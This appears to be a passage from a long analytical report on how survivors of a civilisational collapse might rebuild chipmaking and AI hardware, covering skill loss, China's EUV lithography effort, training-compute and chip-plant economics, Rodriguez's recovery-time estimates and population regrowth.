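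Isolation would do much more damage. If the 8 million lived in separate groups of 1,000, each with about 200 learners, the limit would be 5.9, below Tasmania's 7.3. Eighty million people in groups of the same size would do no better, because each group would still have only about 200 learners. Roads, boats and a shared language could therefore matter more than an extra 72 million people. Britain had about 8 million people in 1760, when its industrial revolution was beginning, but they lived close together and could learn from the rest of Europe.

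*N* also includes only the people learning a particular craft. Roman Britain had perhaps 3 million people, and even a drastic fall would have left far more than Henrich's critical numbers, but almost none were learning to throw pots on a wheel. Modern industry has many specialities that few people know, and whether anyone who knew a given one survived would depend partly on luck. If 50 people in the world had a skill and each had a 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 40%. With a 0.1% chance each, it would be about 5%. A common trade such as welding would have thousands of survivors in either case.

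Survivors with rare skills would also need somewhere to use them. A chip engineer without a factory could describe the work to an apprentice but could not show it, and people short of food would have more urgent things to learn. If the collapse went any deeper than damaged industry, the advanced trades would probably die out within a generation or two, even if 80 million people lived. Farming, carpentry and simple metalwork would be much more likely to survive because people would need them every day.

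Losing skills would only delay recovery, unless the population stayed small and scattered. The first people to make steel or glass had nobody to teach them, so a large enough society can rediscover how. If survivors fell back to hunting and gathering, they might stay in small groups and keep losing whatever they reinvented, as Henrich thinks Tasmanians did for thousands of years. Farming would end that by feeding more people in one place.

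### What books change

Books would help with hard crafts, provided they survived and people could still read them. Clear instructions should make copies less bad, which lowers α. In the hard-craft example, reducing α from 8 to 7 would cut the critical number of learners from about 1,670 to about 620. But instructions also make people work more alike, which lowers β and leaves fewer lucky improvements. If α and β fell by the same proportion, the critical number would not change.

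Books are better at preserving a standard to aim for. In Henrich's account of Tasmania, a fine bone-worker's methods died with the last person who had watched them. With a book, a reader can go back to a good design after ten generations of bad copies and see that the copies are bad. Books also let a learner use the work of someone who lived on another continent, as the cannon-makers of Saga did with their Dutch manual.

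Even with a good manual, survivors would probably fail many times before they succeeded, as Saga's metalworkers did. They would need enough food, fuel and spare workers to keep trying for years, and a customer willing to pay for the result.

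## China's attempt to build its own chip-printing machines: what rebuilding AI hardware would take

Since about 2019, China has been trying to copy the chipmaking machine that is hardest to build, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It has far more help than Saga's cannon-makers had, including former employees of ASML, the Dutch company that is the only one making the machine. By August 2026, the Chinese prototype had still not produced a chip. China's economy is intact, so its experience is most relevant to a collapse that only damages industry. After a deeper collapse, people would have to rebuild nearly everything that the Chinese engineers can buy.

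### From quartz to a finished processor

Chipmaking starts with quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. Smelters heat it with carbon in an electric furnace to get silicon that is about 99% pure. That is much too impure for transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, because chipmakers control how silicon conducts by adding foreign atoms, sometimes fewer than one per million. Chemists turn the silicon into a liquid that boils at 32°C, distil it repeatedly, and turn it back into silicon with less than one impurity atom per billion.

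Workers then melt the pure silicon in a crucible, dip in a small seed crystal and slowly pull out a single crystal up to 30 centimetres across, which they saw into wafers. The crucible has to hold liquid at more than 1,400°C for days without contaminating it, so it is made of extremely pure quartz. By most estimates, 70% to 90% of that quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks, and chip plants used their stocks in the meantime.

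Survivors on another continent could manage without Spruce Pine. Chemists can make equally pure silica from distilled liquids at a higher cost. Survivors could also grow silicon crystals by the float-zone method, which melts a narrow band of an upright silicon rod and needs no crucible. Its wafers reach only about 20 centimetres across, but that was the industry's standard size in the 1990s.

The next stage, lithography, works rather like printing a photograph:

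1. Workers coat the wafer with a chemical that reacts to light.
2. A machine projects a pattern onto it, usually by shining light through a patterned plate called a mask.
3. A developer washes away the parts that the light changed.
4. Other machines etch the bare areas, fire foreign atoms into them or cover them with metal.
5. The plant repeats all this for dozens of layers and lines up each one with the layer below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

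An advanced wafer goes through roughly 1,000 steps over about three months. The plant then tests the chips, cuts them apart and packages them. Packaging an AI processor includes mounting stacks of memory chips right beside it, because otherwise the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

Making a chip takes so many steps that a small error rate at each one can ruin most of the chips. If each of 1,000 steps goes right 99.9% of the time, about 37% of the chips work. At 99% per step, only about 1 in 23,000 does. A new team could understand every step and still produce almost nothing, because most of what it would still need to learn is tacit knowledge about why particular steps sometimes fail.

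### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

The smallest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

detail = *k* × λ / *NA*

where λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and *k* depends on the process and is about 0.3 at best. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. They can print details of about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an *NA* of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, so it can print details of about 12.

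Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), lasers produce the light by hitting molten tin 50,000 times a second and heating it to about 200,000°C, and each mirror takes months to make. Even a very good mirror absorbs about 30% of the light, so about 2% is left after 11 reflections.

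ASML built a working prototype of an EUV machine in 2001, but people couldn't buy chips made with the technology until 2019. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV. Three of ASML's customers, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, bought shares in the company in 2012 and paid for some of the research. Only a handful of firms can use a machine that costs around $250 million, so a second developer would have struggled to earn back its costs.

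ASML also depends on about 5,000 suppliers, including two German firms, Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers. Survivors who found a complete set of ASML's drawings would still have to replace these companies and the companies that supply them.

### The copy in Shenzhen

Reuters' account of the Chinese project comes mostly from anonymous sources who know the project well. A team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The team could not make its machine as small as ASML's most advanced one, which is about the size of a school bus, so it built one that fills most of a factory floor. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

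China began recruiting semiconductor experts from abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at about $420,000. The Shenzhen team included recently retired ASML engineers who worked under false names. According to Reuters' sources, copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. The team also took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through middlemen. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while a camera at each desk filmed their work. The footage may capture details that a written report would leave out. The biggest gap was in the optics, because the team could not get mirrors like Zeiss's.

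Progress since then looks slow. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the EUV prototype had still made no chips. In October a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source and said 90% of its components were Chinese. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), it produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use them profitably. The experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks such announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless.

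The Chinese engineers probably have only parts of an EUV machine to study. In June 2026, American officials suspected that a whole machine had reached China, but ASML denied it, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). ASML later gave the officials a list of its machines, with 314 running worldwide, 26 retired and none in mainland China, according to 驱动之家's Chinese news report *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026).

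China has done better with the older DUV technology, and it has plenty of whole DUV machines to study. It has begun to produce its own immersion machines, which have water under the lens, as Li (2026) reported in July in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. But James puts Chinese output at about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Ahn said in October that he had not yet heard of any mass production using a DUV machine that China announced a few years ago. Even after a machine is built, it can take years to get a chip plant to rely on it.

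### What survivors would lack

If the Shenzhen team makes chips in 2030, it will have taken about 11 years from the start of the recruitment drive and five from its first prototype. ASML took 18 years from its own prototype, so copying would have saved a lot of time, unlike in the Soviet atomic bomb project. If Jo's experts are right, China won't have a viable machine before about 2036, at least 17 years after the drive began, and copying will have saved little.

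Either way, that is how long one type of machine takes in a country with 1.4 billion people, thousands of engineers on the project and access to nearly everything else a chip plant uses. Survivors of a deep collapse would have no retired ASML staff to hire and no Japanese components to buy. They would also have to develop the lasers, vacuum pumps, chemicals and measuring instruments, many of which depend on one another. An extra century for the whole set would not be surprising, even in a society that had already recovered to the level of the 1950s.

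China also has a harder aim than survivors would. It wants to compete with the best chipmakers in the world, so a slow machine is nearly useless to it, while survivors with no competitors could accept a machine that no company today would buy. ASML rated one of its 250-watt machines at 125 wafers an hour. If speed scales with power, a machine with a 15-watt source could expose about 7.5 wafers an hour. It could make about 50,000 large processors a year if it worked half the time, each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, and each wafer gave 30 good processors. The mirrors and everything else would have to work too, which China has not yet managed.

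### Simpler chips

Survivors could also start with much easier chips, as the first chipmakers did.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Light used to print it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Fairchild's first commercial logic chip | 4 | Mercury lamp |
| 1971 | Intel 4004, the first commercial microprocessor | 2,300 | Mercury lamp |
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 29,000 | Mercury lamp |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | Mercury lamp |
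| 2008 | AMD Radeon HD 4850, a graphics processor | 956 million | DUV laser |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100, an AI processor | 54 billion | DUV laser, with water under the lens |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100, an AI processor | 80 billion | EUV |

One person can make the simplest chips. Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with six transistors in his parents' garage in 2018, while still at school. In 2021 he made one with 100 transistors and details about the same size as those in the Intel 4004. He printed the patterns with a modified video projector and a microscope. At least one of the first 15 chips worked completely.

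Zeloof's chips are good evidence that early chipmaking does not take a huge factory or a large team. They are weaker evidence that survivors of a collapse could make chips, because he bought ready-made wafers, pure chemicals and second-hand laboratory equipment. A society that had fallen to pre-industrial farming would need a chemical industry before it could make wafers.

From the 4004 to the A100, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 24.5 times in 49 years, or once every two years. Survivors might progress faster because they would know which designs had worked, or much more slowly because they would have fewer engineers and less money. At five years per doubling, the same increase would take about 120 years.

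The A100 matters most here because TSMC made it with DUV machines, without any EUV light. DUV machines can print details smaller than 43 nanometres if a plant divides a layer's pattern among several exposures, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, relies on DUV for its own processors. Survivors could also make AI hardware with DUV, so China's slow progress with EUV is a poor measure of how long they would have to wait for it.

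### How long salvaged processors would last

After a milder collapse, people might not have to make new chips for some time. Processors have no moving parts, but they still wear out. Current slowly shifts the metal atoms in their wires, and their thin insulating layers break down. Both happen faster when the chip is hot. Chipmakers usually plan for five to ten years of hard use, but many chips last far longer, and some home computers from the early 1980s still run.

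Meta reported that while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 AI processors under heavy load, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the processors would have a fault each year. If every fault were permanent, half of the processors would be gone in under eight years and 99% in about 50. Many of the faults probably only required a restart, so the true losses should be lower.

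Chips in dry storage should last longer than chips in use, though other parts of the computer would cause trouble. Makers typically rate the flash memory that holds start-up software for only 10 to 20 years. Solder cracks, and moisture corrodes the metal. The oldest integrated circuits are less than 70 years old, so nobody knows how many would work after 200.

Salvaged chip plants would be harder to keep running than salvaged chips, because they need constant supplies of parts and chemicals. *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (快科技, 2026) reports a November 2026 speech in which ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese plants would keep their DUV machines running even if ASML withdrew its engineers. He said other technicians would soon take over the repairs. Fouquet was arguing against a ban on that service, which earns ASML steady money, so he had a reason to play down the difficulty. His claim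 is still plausible for a region that keeps its power, its suppliers and a store of old machines to strip for parts.

If society fell to pre-industrial farming, the chips would almost certainly have stopped working before anyone had a steady current to run them. They would still be useful as examples, because someone with an electron microscope could see the shape of each transistor, though not the temperatures, gases and order of steps used to make it.

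### How good the chips would have to be

Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some models took much less, according to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, covered in a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The strongest may have taken more. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for this, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, and guessed at about 3 × 10^26 for the largest. A reasonable rough guide to what a very capable model took in 2026 is 10^26, though advanced AI might take more.

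The number of chips needed to finish a training run in one year is

chips = *C* / (*u* × *p* × 31.6 million)

where *C* is the number of operations, *p* is a chip's top speed in operations per second, *u* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and 31.6 million is the number of seconds in a year. Large training runs today reach a *u* of about 40%. The Radeon of 2008 had a top speed of about 10^12, so the run would take 7.9 million of them. With the A100, at about 3 × 10^14, it would take 26,000.

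These figures are in chip-years, so people could use fewer chips and wait longer. A tenth as many Radeons would finish in ten years, if they lasted. Power is a bigger problem. At 110 watts each, 7.9 million Radeons would draw about 900 megawatts, nearly the output of a large power station. The A100s would draw about 10 megawatts, or perhaps 20 with cooling and the rest of the computers. One medium-sized dam could supply that. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.8 million data-centre processors in 2023, so after a milder collapse survivors would need to find and power less than 1% of that number.

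A better algorithm lets people train an equally capable model with fewer operations. To estimate how quickly this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted the equation

ability = *k* × ln(operations) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and averages 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

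Suppose survivors keep the best algorithms from a certain year and nothing later. If the sixfold gain applies equally to old hardware, and continues until 2029, they would need these numbers of chips for a year to match a 10^26 model of 2026:

| Top speed of each chip | With algorithms of 2023 | With algorithms of 2026 | With algorithms of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 (a late-1990s home computer) | 1.7 trillion | 7.9 billion | 37 million |
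| 10^12 (Radeon, 2008) | 1.7 billion | 7.9 million | 37,000 |
| 3 × 10^14 (A100, 2020) | 5.7 million | 26,000 | 120 |

In this table, three years of algorithmic progress make almost as much difference as the 12 years of hardware progress between the Radeon and the A100. On these figures, a society could use 2008-level chips if the algorithms of 2029 survived, but it would struggle even with A100s if it had only the algorithms of 2023.

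The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year, mainly because different groups of Meta's models give different values of *k*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of two- to sixfold. If the gain is only twofold, the 2029 figure for the Radeon rises from 37,000 to about a million.

The assumption about old hardware could fail because many new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) explains this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and gives a made-up example in which one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Ho and colleagues assumed that the gain is the same at every size and did not have enough data to test it. Survivors training smaller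 models might therefore gain less from these algorithms.

Memory is the other difficulty. Today's algorithms suit chips that have tens of gigabytes of fast memory and fast connections to one another. A typical Radeon HD 4850 had half a gigabyte. Storing a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes about two terabytes, which would fill 4,000 of these cards before training began. The cards would then spend most of their time passing data to one another. If *u* fell from 40% to 5%, the run would need 63 million Radeons instead of 7.9 million.

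Survivors could avoid part of this problem by designing AI chips for old factories. The Radeon was designed for video games. Google's first AI processor, from 2015, was made with a 28-nanometre process that needs no EUV, and it did 92 trillion simple operations a second. It could run trained models but not train them. If a training chip from a similar plant reached 5 × 10^13 operations a second, the 2026 run would need about 160,000 of them. China's new DUV machines are meant for making 28-nanometre chips. With working AI designs, survivors might get useful hardware from a plant 15 years behind today's best.

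### How large an economy could pay for a chip plant

The first chipmakers had customers at every step. The American missile and Apollo programmes bought most of the early American integrated circuits, at prices that nobody else would pay, and Intel designed the 4004 for a Japanese calculator company. Survivors would also need buyers for their simple chips, perhaps makers of radios, telephone exchanges or machine tools, or they would have no money to develop better ones.

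The world spent about $630 billion on chips in 2024, or roughly 0.6% of its income. Suppose a society spends the same share of its income on chips from a single plant, which lasts five years and costs as much to run over that time as it did to build. To cover both costs, the society's annual income has to be about 67 times the price of building the plant. The prices below are approximate and in today's money. An income of $5,000 a person is roughly what Britain had in the early nineteenth century.

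| Type of plant | Price | Economy needed | People needed at $5,000 each | People needed at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | $50 million | $3.3 billion | 670,000 | 67,000 |
| Mid-2000s | $5 billion | $330 billion | 67 million | 6.7 million |
| Most advanced today | $20 billion | $1.3 trillion | 270 million | 27 million |

On these figures, Britain's 21 million people in 1850 could have paid for a 1970s chip plant many times over, but not for one from the mid-2000s.

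A government could pay for a plant that the market would not support, as China's is trying to do. That would not change the table much, since a public project costing 0.6% of national income is already very large. The United States spent about 0.7% on NASA at the height of Apollo. If its people already had enough to eat, a determined state might manage two or three times as much for a decade.

The table probably understates the economy needed for the most advanced plant, because it assumes that suppliers charge today's prices, which they can do because they sell to many plants. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research. Spread over the 340 machines on its list, that is about €18 million each. If the world had only one chip plant, and it needed ten machines, the research would add €600 million to each, more than twice today's full price. ASML took in $13 billion in a single quarter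 of 2026 (Shilov 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). At that rate, its yearly sales would be about half the size of the British economy in 1850.

Eighty million survivors could support a mid-2000s chip plant at early-nineteenth-century incomes, if they all traded with one another. To support the most advanced kind of plant, they would need an average income of about $17,000. Eight million survivors would need about $167,000 each, more than the average income in any large country today, so they would have to use older chips until their population grew. If their average income reached $50,000 and their population grew by 1% a year, they would reach the 27 million people shown in the table after about 120 years.

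## Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of recovery times

Only a large or fairly rich population could pay for an advanced chip plant, and people who had fallen to hunting and gathering would be very far from being able to. Rodriguez estimated how long such people might take to regain industry, and how likely humanity was to go extinct first. She wrote a rough draft in 2019–20 and published it in 2022 because other researchers were already using it and readers might catch its mistakes. She warned that parts were likely to be "substantially wrong". In the draft, she puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

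### The average wait for industry

Rodriguez assumes that survivors would be farming again within a few years, provided the climate allowed it, so her estimate applies almost unchanged to a collapse that stops at pre-industrial farming. After that, industrialization has the same chance of beginning in any year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it has begun within *t* years is

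1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the average wait. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution.

Rodriguez bases *T* on the roughly 10,000 years between the first farming societies and the British industrial revolution. In her main case, half of reruns of history would have industrialized by the time Britain did, and she gives an average wait of 10,000 years. In her pessimistic case, only a tenth of reruns would have industrialized by then, and the average wait is 90,000 years.

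The main case mistakenly uses 10,000 years as *T*, the average time to industrialize. If half of reruns industrialize within 10,000 years, *T* is 10,000 / ln 2, or about 14,400 years. With an average of 10,000 years, 63% would industrialize in that time. Rodriguez's 90% interval of 500 to 30,000 years also fits an average of 10,000, while an average of 14,400 would give about 740 to 43,000. Correcting the average would make every recovery time in the main case 44% longer, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

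### Five multipliers

Survivors would differ from the first farmers in several ways, and Rodriguez guesses the factor by which each difference would speed up industrialization. A factor below 1 means a delay.

| Difference | Speed-up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 | Fuel and ore are harder to reach, but ruins are full of useful things |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 | Survivors have books to read and machines to study |
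| Population | 1.1 to 3 | Clean water, soap and simple medicine keep more people alive |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 | Property rights, law and the scientific method may outlast the collapse |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 | Some groups may reject technology, but probably not all of them for good |

Some of her examples for the first two rows suggest that recovery would be harder than the original development, and others suggest it would be easier. Most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur is gone, so survivors would have to get sulphur for acid from pyrite, which takes more chemistry. But they might salvage a precision screw, which took 200 to 300 years to develop the first time and makes it much easier to cut more. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.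 She also admits that a surviving example is not always enough to recover a technology. By her account, builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824, although the Pantheon stood in Rome the whole time.

Rodriguez's overall speed-up of 3 to 90 must be the product of the multipliers, although it is described in a note in the draft as their sum. Multiplying them gives 2.7 to 90, while adding them gives 8.6 to 17.5. Multiplying is the right method for effects that compound. Dividing 10,000 years by 2.7 and by 90 gives her main range of about 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by the same figures gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

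Both ranges are too wide if the five guesses are independent, because all five would rarely be at their lowest or highest at once. If each guess's range covers 90% of the possibilities, the combined speed-up would usually fall between about 6.5 and 38. The average wait would then be roughly 270 to 1,500 years in the main case and 2,400 to 14,000 in the pessimistic one. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) gives her best guess as "a couple thousand years at the longest", which is not far above the main-case range.

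All of these figures are averages, and exponentially distributed waiting times vary widely around their average. If the average is 3,700 years, one society in 20 would wait more than 11,000. If the average is 110 years, hunter-gatherers would have a 5% chance of rebuilding industry within six years, which is absurdly short. A realistic model would need a minimum delay as well as an average one.

### The chance that recovery comes before extinction

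If the average time until extinction is *H* years, the yearly chances of re-industrialization and extinction are 1/*T* and 1/*H*. The chance that recovery comes first is its share of the two, *r* / (*r* + *h*) as before:

(1/*T*) / (1/*T* + 1/*H*) = *H* / (*H* + *T*)

Rodriguez takes her values of *H* from the natural extinction rates of Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They concluded from the 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Their limit for the genus *Homo* is 1 in 870,000 per year.

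With *H* at 14,000 and *T* at 10,000, the chance of recovery is 14,000 / 24,000, or 58%, which is Rodriguez's figure for survivors who get no help from books or ruins. With *H* at 870,000, her pessimistic range gives 97% to 99.9%. She seems to have rounded the lowest speed-up to 3, which makes the longest average wait 30,000 years. With a wait of 33,000 years, the 97% becomes 96%.

The table shows the results of rerunning the formula with these hazards and with a much higher one, 1 in 1,000 per year, which represents dangers that people create.

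| Average wait for industry | *H* = 870,000 | *H* = 87,000 | *H* = 14,000 | *H* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 96% | 79% | 21% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 73% | 30% | 3% |
| 300,000 years | 74% | 22% | 4% | 0.3% |

The human-made hazard in the last column would be unlikely to stay that high for the whole wait. Hunter-gatherers cannot make nuclear weapons or engineer viruses, and the weapons they inherited would decay. Modern warheads generally use tritium, for example, and half of any supply decays in about 12 years. The danger would return once people had rebuilt enough industry to do either. If the natural hazard applied for most of the wait and the hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year applied only for the final 200 years, the chance of surviving those 200 years would be 82%, and Rodriguez's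 97% would fall to about 79%.

### What the estimate depends on

The biggest speed-up in Rodriguez's draft comes from leaving out the period before farming. *Homo sapiens* took up to 300,000 years to reach industry, and nearly all of that time fell in this period. She leaves it out because people took up farming so soon after the climate allowed it. This shortens the wait about thirtyfold before any of the five multipliers is applied. The bottom row of the table shows the result with the period included.

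Leaving it out is reasonable if survivors start farming while seeds of domesticated crops are still alive. Maize cannot sow itself, and seeds in an unpowered vault will not last for thousands of years. If people hunted and gathered for long enough, they might have to domesticate wild plants again, which took the first farmers many generations. A commenter on the draft added that a catastrophe that destroyed the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize, would have ruled out every early farming civilization except the Andean one. Climate may not fully explain when farming began. Another warm period began about 130,000 years ago, and nobody seems to have farmed then, although far fewer people were alive to try.

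The multiplier for institutions matters most. Taking the middle of each range, all five multipliers together speed up recovery about 16 times, but the other four speed it up only about 2 times. Without the institutions multiplier, the pessimistic range for the average wait would be 10,000 to 165,000 years, and even with *H* at 870,000 years, the chance of recovery could be as low as 84%.

Rodriguez calls this multiplier very speculative. She argues that institutions and customs often outlast buildings and tools, and that Europe would have got through the Middle Ages much faster if people had understood and applied the scientific method. Mokyr's explanation of the Industrial Revolution gives her some support, because it gives culture more weight than coal or wages. But Britain lost its coinage soon after Roman rule ended, even though it remained a farming society. Bands of hunter-gatherers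 would have no courts, banks or universities to preserve. The scientific method could survive in books, but she has already counted books under knowledge.

Her method also treats the multipliers as permanent, although she expects books to last for centuries at most, and only in dry places. People could keep copying them, but a society that had waited 20,000 years for industry would probably have little of our writing left. Suppose the middle speed-up of 16 lasts 1,000 years and then disappears. In the pessimistic case, only 16% of societies would re-industrialize in those 1,000 years, and the rest would face the original average wait of 90,000 years. With *H* at 870,000, the chance of recovery would be about 92%, compared with 99% if the speed-up lasted forever, so slow recovery is riskier than the draft suggests.

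Commenters asked what Rodriguez meant by recovery, since the draft refers both to industry and to current levels of technology. One took it to mean a return to roughly the technology of 1945, when people first had weapons that might destroy humanity. Her figure of 10,000 years covers only the time up to the Industrial Revolution, so the wait for AI would be longer. It originally took about 250 years to get from there to AI processors. Adding 250 years makes little difference to a wait of 3,700 years, but it more than triples her shortest figure. Survivors could not shorten the 250 years by her maximum factor of 90, because that would mean going from steam engines to AI processors in less than three years.

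Another commenter guessed that recovery from hunting and gathering to industrial society would take about 200 years, with half of that spent reaching something like ancient Athens. On this view, the first inventors lost most of their time because they did not know what to invent, and survivors would know. This is a fair criticism of capping the knowledge multiplier at 2. Japan industrialized in a few decades once it had technical books, although it could also buy machines. Still, 200 years leaves little time for the population to grow back, and AI would come later than industry. It seems safer to use Rodriguez's model to estimate whether a civilization would recover than to estimate when.

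### Warming that lasts longer than the collapse

By 2022, Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when writing the draft, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's levels.

Because this wait has a fixed length, the exponential formula does not apply, and the chance of surviving for *D* years is e^(−*D*/*H*). If warming ruled out farming everywhere for 200,000 years, humanity would have a 79% chance of lasting that long with *H* at 870,000, a 10% chance with *H* at 87,000, and less than a one in a million chance with *H* at 14,000. These three values of *H* often give fairly similar answers in Rodriguez's other cases, but here the answer depends almost entirely on which one is used.

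It would take extraordinary warming to stop farming everywhere, and Rodriguez does not claim that this would happen. Parts of Canada and Siberia would become warm enough for crops, though many of their soils are poor. The danger also depends on how much fuel people burn before the collapse, because a society without industry would emit very little. After a collapse in the next few decades, people could probably still farm somewhere, though they might have to move a long way.

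### Whether the population would grow back

Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that if a catastrophe killed 90% of people, the population could return to its previous size in about 100 years. This assumes growth of 2.2% a year, the highest global rate on record, reached in the 1960s. She said recovery would take about 240 years at the slower growth rate of earlier farming societies.

The slower figure still implies growth of nearly 1% a year. Between the beginning of farming and 1750, the world's population grew by about 0.04% a year on average, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes more than 5,000 years. Farming populations with plenty of empty land have grown much faster. Colonial North America's population doubled about every 25 years, partly because of immigration. Survivors would also have spare land, so 1% growth is possible for a while if most of their children live.

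Some economists doubt that the population would grow back at all. Geruso and Spears point out in *With a Whimper* (2023) that two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace their own generation. Replacement takes slightly more than two children per woman when nearly all children survive. In 27 countries with good records, average lifetime births per woman have fallen below 1.9 for women born since 1950, and have not risen above 2 again in any of them.

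If every country settled at the American fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, births would fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 to 10 million by 2445. Geruso and Spears argue that nothing automatically stops the decline in fertility at two children, because couples choose the size of their own families without anyone choosing the average. The published version, *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025), presents this as a risk, not a certainty.

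Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, ask what would happen after a sudden loss of people. They compare three models of how many children people have:

- In the social determinants model, customs fix the size of families. If half the population dies, customs do not change, so the population stays half as large as it would otherwise have been.
- In the Malthusian model, land and other natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population is back at its old limit.
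- In the Barro–Becker model, named after two economists, survivors are richer and can afford more children. But workers are scarce, so wages rise, and time spent on children costs parents more in lost pay.

Only the Malthusian model guarantees regrowth. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of the Barro–Becker model, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than 13%, but a larger loss grows over time. According to the published chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), this growth is greatest for a loss of about 35%, which eventually becomes almost 2.4 times as large, leaving the population more than 80% smaller than it would have been. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on these exact numbers.

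Their more robust result concerns disasters that kill people and destroy equipment in the same proportion. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, each survivor has as much equipment as before. Wages stay the same, so parents in the Barro–Becker model have no economic reason to have more or fewer children. In Alexandrie's summary of the chapter, even the Malthusian model predicts no regrowth if the disaster also destroys natural resources, such as farmland, in the same proportion.

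These arguments are weakest for the deep collapse that Rodriguez considers. The 27 countries all have schools, cities and modern contraception, which people living by hunting or simple farming would mostly lose. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility, because people had fewer children as they grew richer. But land did limit the population of pre-industrial farmers, so the Malthusian model, the only one that guarantees regrowth, suits them best. Still, there is reason not to be too confident, because Geruso and Spears mention that French families began to shrink in the 1700s, before the country had much industry.

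The arguments are much stronger for a milder collapse, in which survivors keep modern habits and some modern medicine. At 1.66 children per woman, a population roughly halves every century. If 800 million people survived and had children at that rate, they would fall below 270 million after about 150 years, too few to pay for today's most advanced type of chip plant on an income of $5,000 each. They would have to rebuild the chip industry before then, or become richer as their numbers fell.

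Fertility might also fall again as a society re-industrialized, before its population was large enough to support the production of advanced chips. Britain's population more than tripled in the nineteenth century, so a recovering society may have time to grow considerably first. Geruso and Spears add that some costs do not shrink with the population. A tax of 0.1% on 10 billion people raises more than a tax of 50% on 10 million people with the same incomes. They also expect a smaller population to produce fewer new ideas, though that would matter less to survivors, who would mostly be copying old ones.

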